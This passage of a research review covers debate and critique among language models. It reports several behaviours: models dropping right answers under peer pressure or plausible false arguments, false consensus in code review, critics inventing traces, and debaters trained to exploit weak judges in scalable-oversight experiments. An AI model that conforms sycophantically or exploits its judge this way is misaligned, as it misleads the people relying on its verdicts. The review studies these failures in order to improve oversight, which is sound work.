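Some models abandon right answers when told, without reasons, that they are wrong. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers showed a model its own first answer to a chemistry question and told it that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The message therefore carried no information, and the best response was to ignore it. The model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers, depending on its stage of training, and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. Even the most favorable pair of rates would raise accuracy only for a model that started below about 22 percent. The model saw its earlier answer but not its earlier reasoning, which may have made a right answer easier to give up.

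A bare verdict can help much more when it is always true and the answering model can find the reason for itself. *Seq@K* (2026) compared five attempts with feedback after each failure to five independent attempts. On two programming benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 17 and 26 points higher when it was told only that its code had failed than it did with independent attempts. *Seq@K* attributes this gain to Sonnet's ability to work out why its code had failed. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same feedback made a difference of at most 3.3 points.

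On a different set of tasks, graded against a rubric, telling a model only that its answer had failed raised scores by about 1 point on average across six models. Critiques written with access to the rubric led models to meet many more of the criteria they had missed than independent retries did. The failure messages and critiques written without the rubric led them to meet about as many as the retries.

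That last result suggests that giving reasons does not in itself make a critique useful. The critiques written without the rubric gave more detail than "failed", but apparently little that the answerer could not have thought of on another attempt. A critic usually has no rubric, so its reasons help only if it notices something the answerer missed or runs a test the answerer did not run.

### Separating reasons from stances

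A model that changes its answer after reading a critique may have found the reasons convincing, or it may have changed because another model disagreed or just because it answered the question a second time. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these causes.

Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete records. That gave 5,200 cases, each consisting of one copy and one question. In every case, the copy answered again under three separate conditions, always starting from the same first answer:

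- Under *self-reflection*, it saw its own previous answer and a request to reconsider.
- Under *stance only*, it also saw the answers of the other four copies.
- Under *full reasoning*, it saw those answers and the reasoning behind them.

The middle two columns below cover the 5,200 cases of disagreement. The last column gives the accuracy of the five copies' majority vote on all 4,900 questions.

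| Condition | Changed answer (%) | Accuracy of single copies (%) | Accuracy of majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.88 | 76.22 |
| Self-reflection | 36.98 | 42.17 | 77.35 |
| Stance only | 46.85 | 44.48 | 77.18 |
| Full reasoning | 50.56 | 45.87 | 77.35 |

The copies changed 37 percent of their answers when they reconsidered without any information from a peer. In the stance-only condition, they changed 2,436 answers, and in 1,342 of those cases the copy had also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same option. A study without the reconsider-alone control would have attributed all 2,436 changes to the other copies.

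The 37 percent figure should not be carried over to other settings. It comes from questions on which the copies already disagreed, which are likely the ones where GPT-4o was least sure. The rate also depends on the wording of the request and on the model. On 198 difficult science questions from another test, GPQA-Diamond, a request to "answer again" changed 8.8 percent of answers, while a request to "reconsider" changed 16.7 percent. On MMLU-Pro, the self-reflection rate was 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed its answers less often (48 percent) when it could see its peers' answers.

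Hao and colleagues measured the effect of the stances themselves by taking the 3,277 cases in which GPT-4o had kept its answer under self-reflection. In 960 of them, or 29.3 percent, it switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition. They call this *strict conformity*. The copy saw only letters and no arguments, so it was responding to bare disagreement. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the switches may have been chance, because the model might keep an answer the first time it reconsiders and change it the next. Three first attempts at the GPQA-Diamond questions, made under identical conditions, gave different answers in 22.4 percent of pairs.

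Switching after seeing only the other copies' answers can be reasonable, because four other answers carry some information. Hao and colleagues compared copies that started right with copies that started wrong but had at least one right peer, adjusting for how many peers shared the copy's first answer. When copies saw only answers, those that started wrong switched to the right one in 33.1 percent of cases, and those that started right switched to a wrong one in 24.4 percent.

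When the copies also saw the reasoning, both rates rose, to 40.4 and 32.1 percent, and the gap between them stayed at about 8 points. The reasoning seems to have made copies more willing to switch in either direction. If they had been checking it, helpful switches should have become more common and harmful ones rarer. In the 98 cases where a copy was right and none of its four peers agreed with it, the copy switched to a wrong answer 68.4 percent of the time after seeing their answers, and 95.9 percent of the time after also seeing their reasoning.

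The 487 cases in which only the reasoning changed a copy's answer support the same conclusion. These copies kept their answers under both self-reflection and stance only, but adopted a peer's answer under full reasoning. They corrected 146 wrong answers, changed 166 right answers to wrong ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in the remaining 175 cases.

Full reasoning still gave the highest accuracy for single copies, but it did not improve the majority vote over self-reflection. Compared with self-reflection, it changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. One reason may be that when a copy switches to a right answer the majority already holds, its own accuracy rises but the vote stays the same. Another may be that the right answer was often missing. Among the copies that were wrong and had kept their answer under self-reflection, 49 percent had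 no peer with the right answer.

A further test shows that a single correct answer, given without reasons, does little against a majority. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and invented the four peers' answers. When no peer was right, GPT-4o's accuracy on the second attempt was 5.6 percent. When one peer was right and the other three agreed on the same wrong answer, it was 14.0 percent. Accuracy rose to 61.2 percent with two right peers and 89.2 percent with three. Because the peers gave no reasons, GPT-4o had little besides the number of peers behind each answer to help it choose.

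These results all come from copies of one model answering multiple-choice questions in a single round. A different model might supply reasoning that four more copies of GPT-4o could not, but that would help only if the answerer could tell good reasoning from bad.

### Persuasive reasons that are false

Hao and colleagues tested this with one invented peer that always gave a wrong answer, varying only how the peer presented it. In the first version the peer just stated the answer, and in the second it also asserted that the answer was correct. The third version added generic text that would fit any question, such as a remark that the option suits the overall context and that there is no clear reason to exclude it. The fourth added a plausible but false argument about the question itself, written by GPT-5.4.

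The table gives the percentage of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| Generic text | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| Plausible false argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

Adding an assertion of correctness to the wrong answer had no measurable effect on how often GPT-4o adopted it. Generic text with no information about the question raised the rate by 13 points, and the false argument raised it by another 9. With the generic text, DeepSeek adopted the wrong answer 12 points less often than with the assertion, and Qwen showed no clear difference between the two. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often after the false argument.

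The absolute rates are too high to apply to ordinary debates. Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of giving up a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. They also presented the right answer to each model as its own previous answer, although GPT-4o had actually given that answer first in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had first given the answer that the invented peer proposed, so it may have been returning to its own opinion. Because the cases and messages came from GPT-4o's failures, the lower rates for DeepSeek and Qwen do not prove that those models are harder to mislead in general.

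The comparison between messages is more reliable, though the longer messages could have had an effect just by being longer. In a second run with other materials, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 63.6 percent of cases from the bare answer, 65.6 percent from generic text and 77.8 percent from a false argument. The large effect of generic text had nearly disappeared, but the effect of the false argument had not. (When no peer answer appeared at all, GPT-4o chose the same wrong option 8.2 percent of the time.)

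Reasons give the answerer something to check, but an answerer that doesn't check them can end up worse off than with a bare verdict, because a plausible false argument is more persuasive than a bare "wrong". The same danger arises when a separate judge accepts the critique without checking it. So an exchange that requires critics to give reasons also needs the answerer or judge to check them.

### Rules for settling an objection

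Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tried to make models cite evidence when they disagree about computer code. Their system has a main agent that writes the code and a reviewer that lists its bugs. A third participant audits the review. It reports which of the listed bugs are not real and which real ones the reviewer missed. (Qiu and Gill call it the critic, but "auditor" avoids confusion with a critic that reads the answer directly.)

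The reviewer and the auditor exchange messages until they agree or reach five rounds, and the code stays unchanged during the exchange. The main agent then revises the code, and a new review begins. The process ends when the reviewer and auditor agree on their first pass that there is nothing to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all three roles, so the results concern the rules of the exchange, not the benefit of a second model.

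On 105 programming problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, the code passed 87 percent of the time. Code without any review passed 77 percent, and so did code that one reviewer had checked. MARS, a system with three independent reviewers and a fourth model that combines their reviews, reached 82 percent. (That figure comes from Qiu and Gill's table. Their text gives 85, which does not fit the five-point lead they report over MARS.)

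When the system then reviewed real code, the auditor made the reviews worse. Qiu and Gill ran the reviewer and auditor on 100 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and GPT-5.2 compared the resulting comments with those of human reviewers. The F1 score was 0.457 with the auditor and 0.495 for a single reviewer without one.

Two of the transcripts suggest why. In one, the reviewer listed a real bug and several hedged concerns. The auditor agreed with all of them and added a speculation of its own, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the code and the auditor objected, naming a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a confident rebuttal that cited no code. The auditor gave in, and the final review left out the bug. MARS, in which reviewers do not talk to each other,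 caught the same bug.

Qiu and Gill call it *false consensus* when the models agree but nothing in their exchange supports the agreement. Someone who read only the outcome would see that two models had examined and approved the code. The original rules allowed the auditor only two verdicts, agree or disagree, and the exchange ended when the two models agreed. The reviewer could therefore end it with any reply that the auditor accepted, with or without evidence.

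They then changed the prompts so that the auditor had to choose one of three verdicts, each requiring a different action from the reviewer.

| Auditor's verdict | When the auditor uses it | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | It accepts every listed bug and has nothing to add | Keep the whole list unchanged |
| Disagree, with evidence | It can cite code that contradicts a listed bug | Revise or drop that bug in light of the code |
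| Disagree, as a concern | It doubts a listed bug but has no code to cite | Find code that confirms the bug and keep it, or code that refutes it and drop it |

Under the third verdict, an auditor may raise a suspicion without giving reasons, and the reviewer must go back to the code before accepting or dismissing it. This fits the Bayes example, where an objection that lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.53 is a good reason to recheck an answer but a poor reason to change it. The instructions are less clear about what happens if the search finds nothing. The auditor's prompt implies that the reviewer should then drop the bug, while the reviewer's prompt calls for code in either case.

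With the new prompts, F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. The next best, two independent reviewers, scored 0.503. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Qiu and Gill wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark and reported the improvement on the same 100 pull requests, without margins of error. The judge also counts a valid comment as a mistake if no human reviewer made it.

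Another change in the new prompts could explain some of the gain. The reviewer must now include any missed bug that the auditor adds, under any of the three verdicts, and the auditor doesn't have to cite code for it. This would have saved the real bug in the second transcript, but only by making the reviewer accept the auditor's word. The auditor needs evidence to question a bug already on the list, but can still add a new one without any.

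Another of Qiu and Gill's cases, which used the original two verdicts, shows how an unsupported concern can do harm. The task was to add one option to a function in astropy, an astronomy library. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately. The auditor did not reject the question as irrelevant, and the main agent rewrote more of the code to address it. The result failed the tests, which a 24-line change written without review had passed.

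### Requiring a reason for changing an answer

A rule can also apply to the model that may change its answer. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, found that models in multi-agent debate often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one that sounded confident. When two answers differed, the models also tended to choose the one with the longer explanation, even if its logic was weak.

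Their remedy is a prompt called *Reflect-Critique-Refine*. Each model first states why its own answer might be wrong. It then examines the reasoning of two peers and names a specific flaw in each, or a step it cannot verify. It may then change its answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning, which rules out copying a peer's answer and argument unchanged.

Srivastava and colleagues compared this with the debate prompt of Du and colleagues, testing eight models in debates with three participants each. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points on grade-school mathematics, 3.7 points on a harder version of the same test and 0.7 points on science questions. On the harder mathematics test, the rate at which models switched to a peer's wrong answer without adding new reasoning fell from 0.28 to 0.13.

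That last drop sounds more impressive than the gains in accuracy, but part of it may come from how the rate is defined. A model that switches to a wrong answer no longer counts if it adds an argument of its own, even a bad one. A prompt that demands new reasoning could therefore lower the rate without preventing any wrong switches. The higher accuracy shows that something did improve, but not how much of the improvement came from better checking.

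It is also unclear which instruction helped. In the prompts they print, Srivastava and colleagues ask each model to look for errors in every solution and to explain why it is defending, correcting or abandoning its answer, but they do not mention the quota of two peers or the rule about a new step. The quota could also do harm. In a debate among three models, each has only two peers, so it has to find something to object to in both, even if one of them is entirely correct.

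Hao and colleagues tried a similar instruction in their stance-only condition. They told GPT-4o to change its answer only if it could identify a concrete reason why the first answer was wrong and the alternative better. Its peers had given no reasons, so it had to find one itself. Hao and colleagues used the instruction only in the fifth of cases where a statistical model predicted that GPT-4o was most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from −3.5 to +2.0, so there was no detectable effect on accuracy.

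The same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in a group of cases that Hao and colleagues selected because GPT-4o had started with the right answer and seemed likely to lose it, so switching could only do harm. In practice, nobody can select such cases without already knowing the answers. A demand for reasons makes the answerer more cautious, which helps only if it can judge reasons well enough to accept the good ones.

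### Disagreement on request

In the opinion debates that Qian ran, models given no instruction about tone reported strong agreement with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they answered. Hostile instructions, which told the models to test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason, made strong agreement much rarer, but most final choices stayed the same.

In debates between two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, most replies under hostile instructions moved only as far as qualified agreement. Twelve percent leaned towards disagreement, compared with 44 percent when the two models came from different developers. The labels mostly matched the content of the replies. A judge from another model family read the replies without seeing the labels and gave the same rating in 82 to 92 percent of cases.

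Qian then privately instructed one model, in 300 cases, to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering, and it always complied. The share of the other model's replies that reported strong agreement dropped from 50 percent to 6 percent. But that model changed its choice in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent when Qian ran the same debates without the instruction.

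Models did change their choices when they strongly agreed with a peer's pushback. They switched in 55 to 100 percent of such turns, depending on the committee, though no committee had more than 20. In one of these turns, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had not considered. Qian suggests giving models different information or tools instead of relying on differences in how they behave, but did not test this.

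The models Qian tested were much steadier than GPT-4o was in Hao and colleagues' experiment, but the two sets of rates are not comparable. They were newer models discussing opinions, and Qian did not restrict the questions to those on which the models already disagreed.

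## When a critique helps whoever must decide

Whoever must decide has to tell sound objections from false ones, and is often less capable than the models doing the arguing. A critic can still help, because checking one claim is often easier than judging a whole answer. For example, if a critic says a program fails on the list −3, −8, running the program on that list takes less skill than thinking of the list.

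A critic can also support a false objection with something that looks like evidence. In one transcript that Elasky and colleagues published, a critic traced a correct competition program, left out the line that updates a counter, and reported that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the answerer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can't run the program has to redo the trace to find out which model is right.

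### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Early experiments made the judge weaker by hiding information from it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two models a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. Each model argued for a different answer over three rounds, and a judge who had not seen the story chose between the answers. The debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotes matched the text.

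The main comparison was with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Model judges chose correctly 48 percent of the time with no help, 54 percent with a consultant and 76 percent with a debate. For human judges the figures were 60, 78 and 88 percent. Model judges also became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when the consultants were.

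These gains depended on the marked quotes. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. So the experiment mostly shows that debate can pass evidence to someone who lacks it. In an ordinary review, the judge can see the question and the whole answer but may lack the skill to assess them.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four judge models of equal or lower ability. When the judges couldn't see the source article, debate helped all but the weakest, but all four did even better when they could just read the article.

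On questions about mathematics, logic and science, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than without one, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

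Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for an answer it had chosen. When judges heard only this consultant, they tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent, which had to attack every answer, including correct ones, made judges much better at noticing wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### A critic that is free to agree

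In the judged debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the critic was a second copy of the answerer and was free to agree with the answer. Both then argued for their positions before a less capable judge, which could see the problem, the answer and all the arguments. Because the critic and answerer were the same model, the experiment shows the effect of adding a critic but not the effect of using a different model as the critic.

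Elasky and colleagues took the problems from two benchmarks. They used 976 programming competition problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They also used 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. An answer to a puzzle counts only if every cell is right.

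The baseline was *open consultancy*, in which the answerer defends its own answer without a critic. This is a fairer comparison than the consultancy of Khan and colleagues, because the answerer is not assigned an answer to defend.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. Accuracy would overrate a judge that accepts every answer. If 75 percent of answers are right, such a judge is 75 percent accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 43 percent because it never recognises a wrong answer.

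In the table, the last two columns give the wrong answers that the judge accepted, as a percentage of all answers.

| Answerer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Wrongly accepted, consultancy | Wrongly accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
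| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 | 14.9 |

The first three gains were statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate. The last two changes were not significant, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about three to five points.

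Where the critic helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The larger Qwen model got about 26 percent of the programming problems wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 60 percent of those wrong answers when it saw only the answerer's defence, and a third when there was also a critic.

A one-sided defence made both correct and wrong answers more convincing to Opus 4.5. When it saw only the answer, it often rejected correct solutions, and these mistakes made up 21.0 percent of all its verdicts. Adding the answerer's defence cut them to 2.5 percent but raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 16.0 to 27.7 percent. When a critic also took part, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 0.8 percent and wrongly accepted 18.5 percent.

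More argument of the same kind did not help as the critique did. On the programming problems, a second consultant that defended its own separate answer did not significantly improve the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller one worse. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairings that improved, removing the later speeches left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged.

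### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues explain that the pairings differ because a critique helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critique instead of just summarising it.

The next table gives a measure of each. The error columns show how often the critic's stance was wrong and how often the judge, seeing only the answer, gave the wrong verdict. The other columns show how often the judge did its own checking, such as tracing a program or deriving a puzzle's rule, when its verdict was correct. All figures are percentages.

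| Critic and judge | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, answer only | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 10.7 | 21.7 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 24.2 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 21.9 | 37.0 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 20.3 | 16.7 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 23.7 | 25.1 | 67 | 53 |

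In the three pairings that gained, the critic made far fewer mistakes than the judge. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge or worse. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough to produce a gain.

The two judges that did not benefit also checked less often when there was a critic. The drop was largest when they saw only the critic's first message. gpt-oss-20B fell from checking in 67 percent of cases when it saw only the answer to 16 percent, and Qwen3-4B fell from 61 to 25 percent.

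The checking rates are less certain than the error rates. Claude Opus produced them by reading transcripts and filling in a questionnaire. Nobody has compared its reviews with a human's, and the judge it reviewed was from its own model family. For the programming problems, each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts, so differences of about ten points mean little, but the fall from 82 to 31 is much larger.

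### One objection checked and one ignored

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. (A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.) The larger Qwen model's program treated s as too small only if s was less than n. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

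Without a critic, the judge retraced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum total, the judge derived it independently and tried n = 3 and s = 3. Three nodes give a total of at least 5, so no such tree exists, but the program would have tried to build one. The judge rejected the program, which had failed six of its ten hidden tests.

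In another problem, gpt-oss-120B wrote a program that prints 4 when the input is 0, but the correct output is 1. The critic named this input but mistakenly said that the program would print 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, although the program contained no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and gave its confidence as 0.99.

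In that second case, the critic had done nearly everything asked of it. It named a failing input, and tracing a few lines of code would have confirmed the failure. The judge's table looked like the result of a check, so a system that only requires judges to show their checking could easily have accepted it.

Telling a judge to check can even backfire. The original prompt told judges to trace the code and to name a failing input before rejecting a program. In one case the answerer and critic both correctly said a program worked, but the judge invented a bug, overlooking the line that prevented it. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score with a critic barely moved. That is why the estimated gain from the critic fell to 7.3 points. But the same change made gpt-oss-20B a worse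 judge, partly because it more often returned verdicts the software could not read.

A sound objection doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In pilot debates on mathematics run by Elasky and colleagues, models often reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. A critic could have pointed to a real error and led the judge to reject a correct answer, so the researchers left mathematics out of the main experiment.

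### How far five pairings can support the conditions

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits the pairings they tested. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both present in three pairings and both missing in two, so the study has no example of either one alone. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, so general ability might explain both the gains and these two conditions.

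The figures also leave the role of checking in doubt. With a critic, the three judges that benefited were wrong in 12.1, 8.3 and 19.3 percent of cases, and their critics were wrong in 10.7, 9.1 and 21.9 percent. A judge that always copied its critic's verdict would have done about as well. The judges' accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that they did more than copy, though the transcripts suggest they did.

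Checking matters more when nobody knows whether the critic is better than the judge, because a judge that copies a worse critic takes on mistakes it might have caught by checking. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out in advance whether the critic is better by comparing its verdicts with the judge's on a small set of problems with known answers. They would then run some short debates and read the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

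A stronger judge may achieve much of the same gain. When Elasky and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B judge debates between copies of itself, the critic's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler prompt. The stronger judge scored much higher than the weaker one without a critic, but almost the same with one. The same may apply when an answerer decides whether to accept a critique of its own work. If it is as capable as the critic, the critic has to notice something the answerer didn't to help much.

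### Judges too weak to assess an argument

Some judges may be too weak to follow an argument between two stronger models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative format in which the models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. In its tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the arguing models, the cooperative format did better than debate by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judge, but worse by 3.7 and 2.8 percent for stronger ones. The suggested reason is that a weak judge finds an agreed line of reasoning easier to verify than two opposing cases. The danger is that the two models may agree on something false, with neither left to point out the error.

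*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews research showing that rewarding debaters during training for convincing a weaker judge model makes them better at mathematics but also teaches them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In multi-agent debate, every participant has to assess the others' arguments. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied this with logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either. Usually three models discussed one character at a time. After each discussion, every model could revise its view of that character's role.

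When a model agreed with a wrong majority at the start of a discussion, it had to recognise a good argument against its position or find the mistake itself to correct its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right role in 34.4 percent of such cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent. In one of the teams, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6 percent.

Wu and colleagues then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments. Models that followed the highly rated arguments ended up with the right role more than 90 percent of the time. For those that did not, the rate was usually below 55 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because following a sound argument in a logic puzzle tends to lead to the right answer.

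Good arguments from a strong model also helped its teammates less than good arguments from a weak one did. In puzzles with eight characters, the teammates were right 80 percent of the time after a highly rated argument from GPT-5 mini and 93 percent after one from GPT-4.1 mini. Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models cannot assess the quality of the arguments they receive. But the strong model's teammates are the weaker members of the group, so they might have done worse whatever arguments they received.

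### Scoring a critique by the correction

One way to test whether a critique is useful is to act on it and see what happens. Tests of critics have often checked only whether the verdict was right, but a critic can correctly judge an answer to be wrong and still give a useless or false reason. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess critiques from one such test. The raters judged 30 percent of the critiques to be low quality, yet about 86 percent of those had the right verdict.

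*RealCritic* has a model write a critique and then a corrected solution, and scores the critique by whether that solution is right. The critic makes the correction itself, so the score does not show whether a separate answerer or judge could use the critique.

Tang and colleagues tested six models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. For self-critique, each model reviewed its own solutions. For cross-critique, it reviewed solutions, half of them correct, that a pool of models had written in advance. The table gives the average percentage of correct final solutions.

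| Model | Solving alone | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Self-critique lowered the scores of five models and raised that of o1-mini, the only reasoning model tested. In cross-critique, 50 percent of the solutions were right to begin with, and every model raised that share. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models' own solutions were right 56 to 68 percent of the time, which left self-critique fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil.

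Four of the six models, however, got more questions right by solving them from scratch than by correcting another model's solution. Only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better by correcting.

The results also differed widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On grade-school mathematics, cross-critique raised the share of right solutions from 50 percent to between 85 and 94 percent, but the models could solve at least 89 percent of those problems alone. On the GPQA science questions, cross-critique lowered the share for all six models, to between 27 and 45 percent. Five of the six could solve fewer than half of those questions alone.

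## Giving up right answers to reach agreement

A model that cannot tell whether an objection to its answer is sound may give in and abandon a right answer. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a term they first used for a model's tendency to agree with its user. Between models, the pressure can come from the number of peers that disagree, how confident they sound, labels that mark an answer as a peer's, or instructions to reach agreement.

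### Where the pressure comes from

Agreement among several peers gives a model some reason to doubt its own answer, though less if the peers are copies of one model. The peers' stated confidence is even weaker evidence. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) ran debates between two reasoning models and found that each gave in more often to a more confident opponent. Yet both models were generally as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones. The auditor in Qiu and Gill's code reviews also gave in to confidence when it withdrew its report of a real bug after a confident reply that cited no code.

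In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied the effect of the labels in a standard debate prompt that show a model which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. They ran debates among five copies of a model, with each copy reading one other copy's answer. Among cases where the two answers differed, *conformity* is the share in which the model switched to the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it repeated its own. Conformity was usually higher than obstinacy in the four models they tested, though the reverse was true for Mistral-7B on grade-school mathematics.

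They describe the process with a simple model of belief. Each possible answer has a weight, and the chance of giving an answer is its weight divided by the total. Reading an answer adds to its weight, and the amount added may depend on whose answer it is. If a is the weight before reading and w is the amount added, then

conformity − obstinacy = [(a_peer − a_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / total weight after reading

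Suppose a model starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer, 3 on a peer's and 1 on everything else, and reading each of the two answers adds 1 to that answer's weight. The model then repeats its own answer with probability 7/12 (58 percent) and adopts the peer's with probability 4/12 (33 percent), a gap that comes from the starting weights. If the peer's answer instead gains 8 because it is labeled as a peer's, the probabilities become 7/19 (37 percent) and 11/19 (58 percent). Because of the label, the model now usually adopts an answer that started with half the weight of its own, without having read a better argument for it.

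### Mixing strong and weak models

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Alone, these models answered 82.6, 55.6 and 34.0 percent of MMLU exam questions correctly. Each group debated for two rounds, using the prompt from Du and colleagues, and then voted. The table compares that vote with a vote on the members' answers before the debate. Each figure is an average over five runs of 100 questions.

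| Group | Common sense (%) | Exam questions (%) | Grade-school mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
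| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Debate lowered accuracy in all seven mixed groups on common-sense questions, in five on exam questions and in three on mathematics. Many of the changes are within the margins of error, but the three groups of identical models also lost accuracy on common-sense questions, so all ten groups did worse on them after debate.

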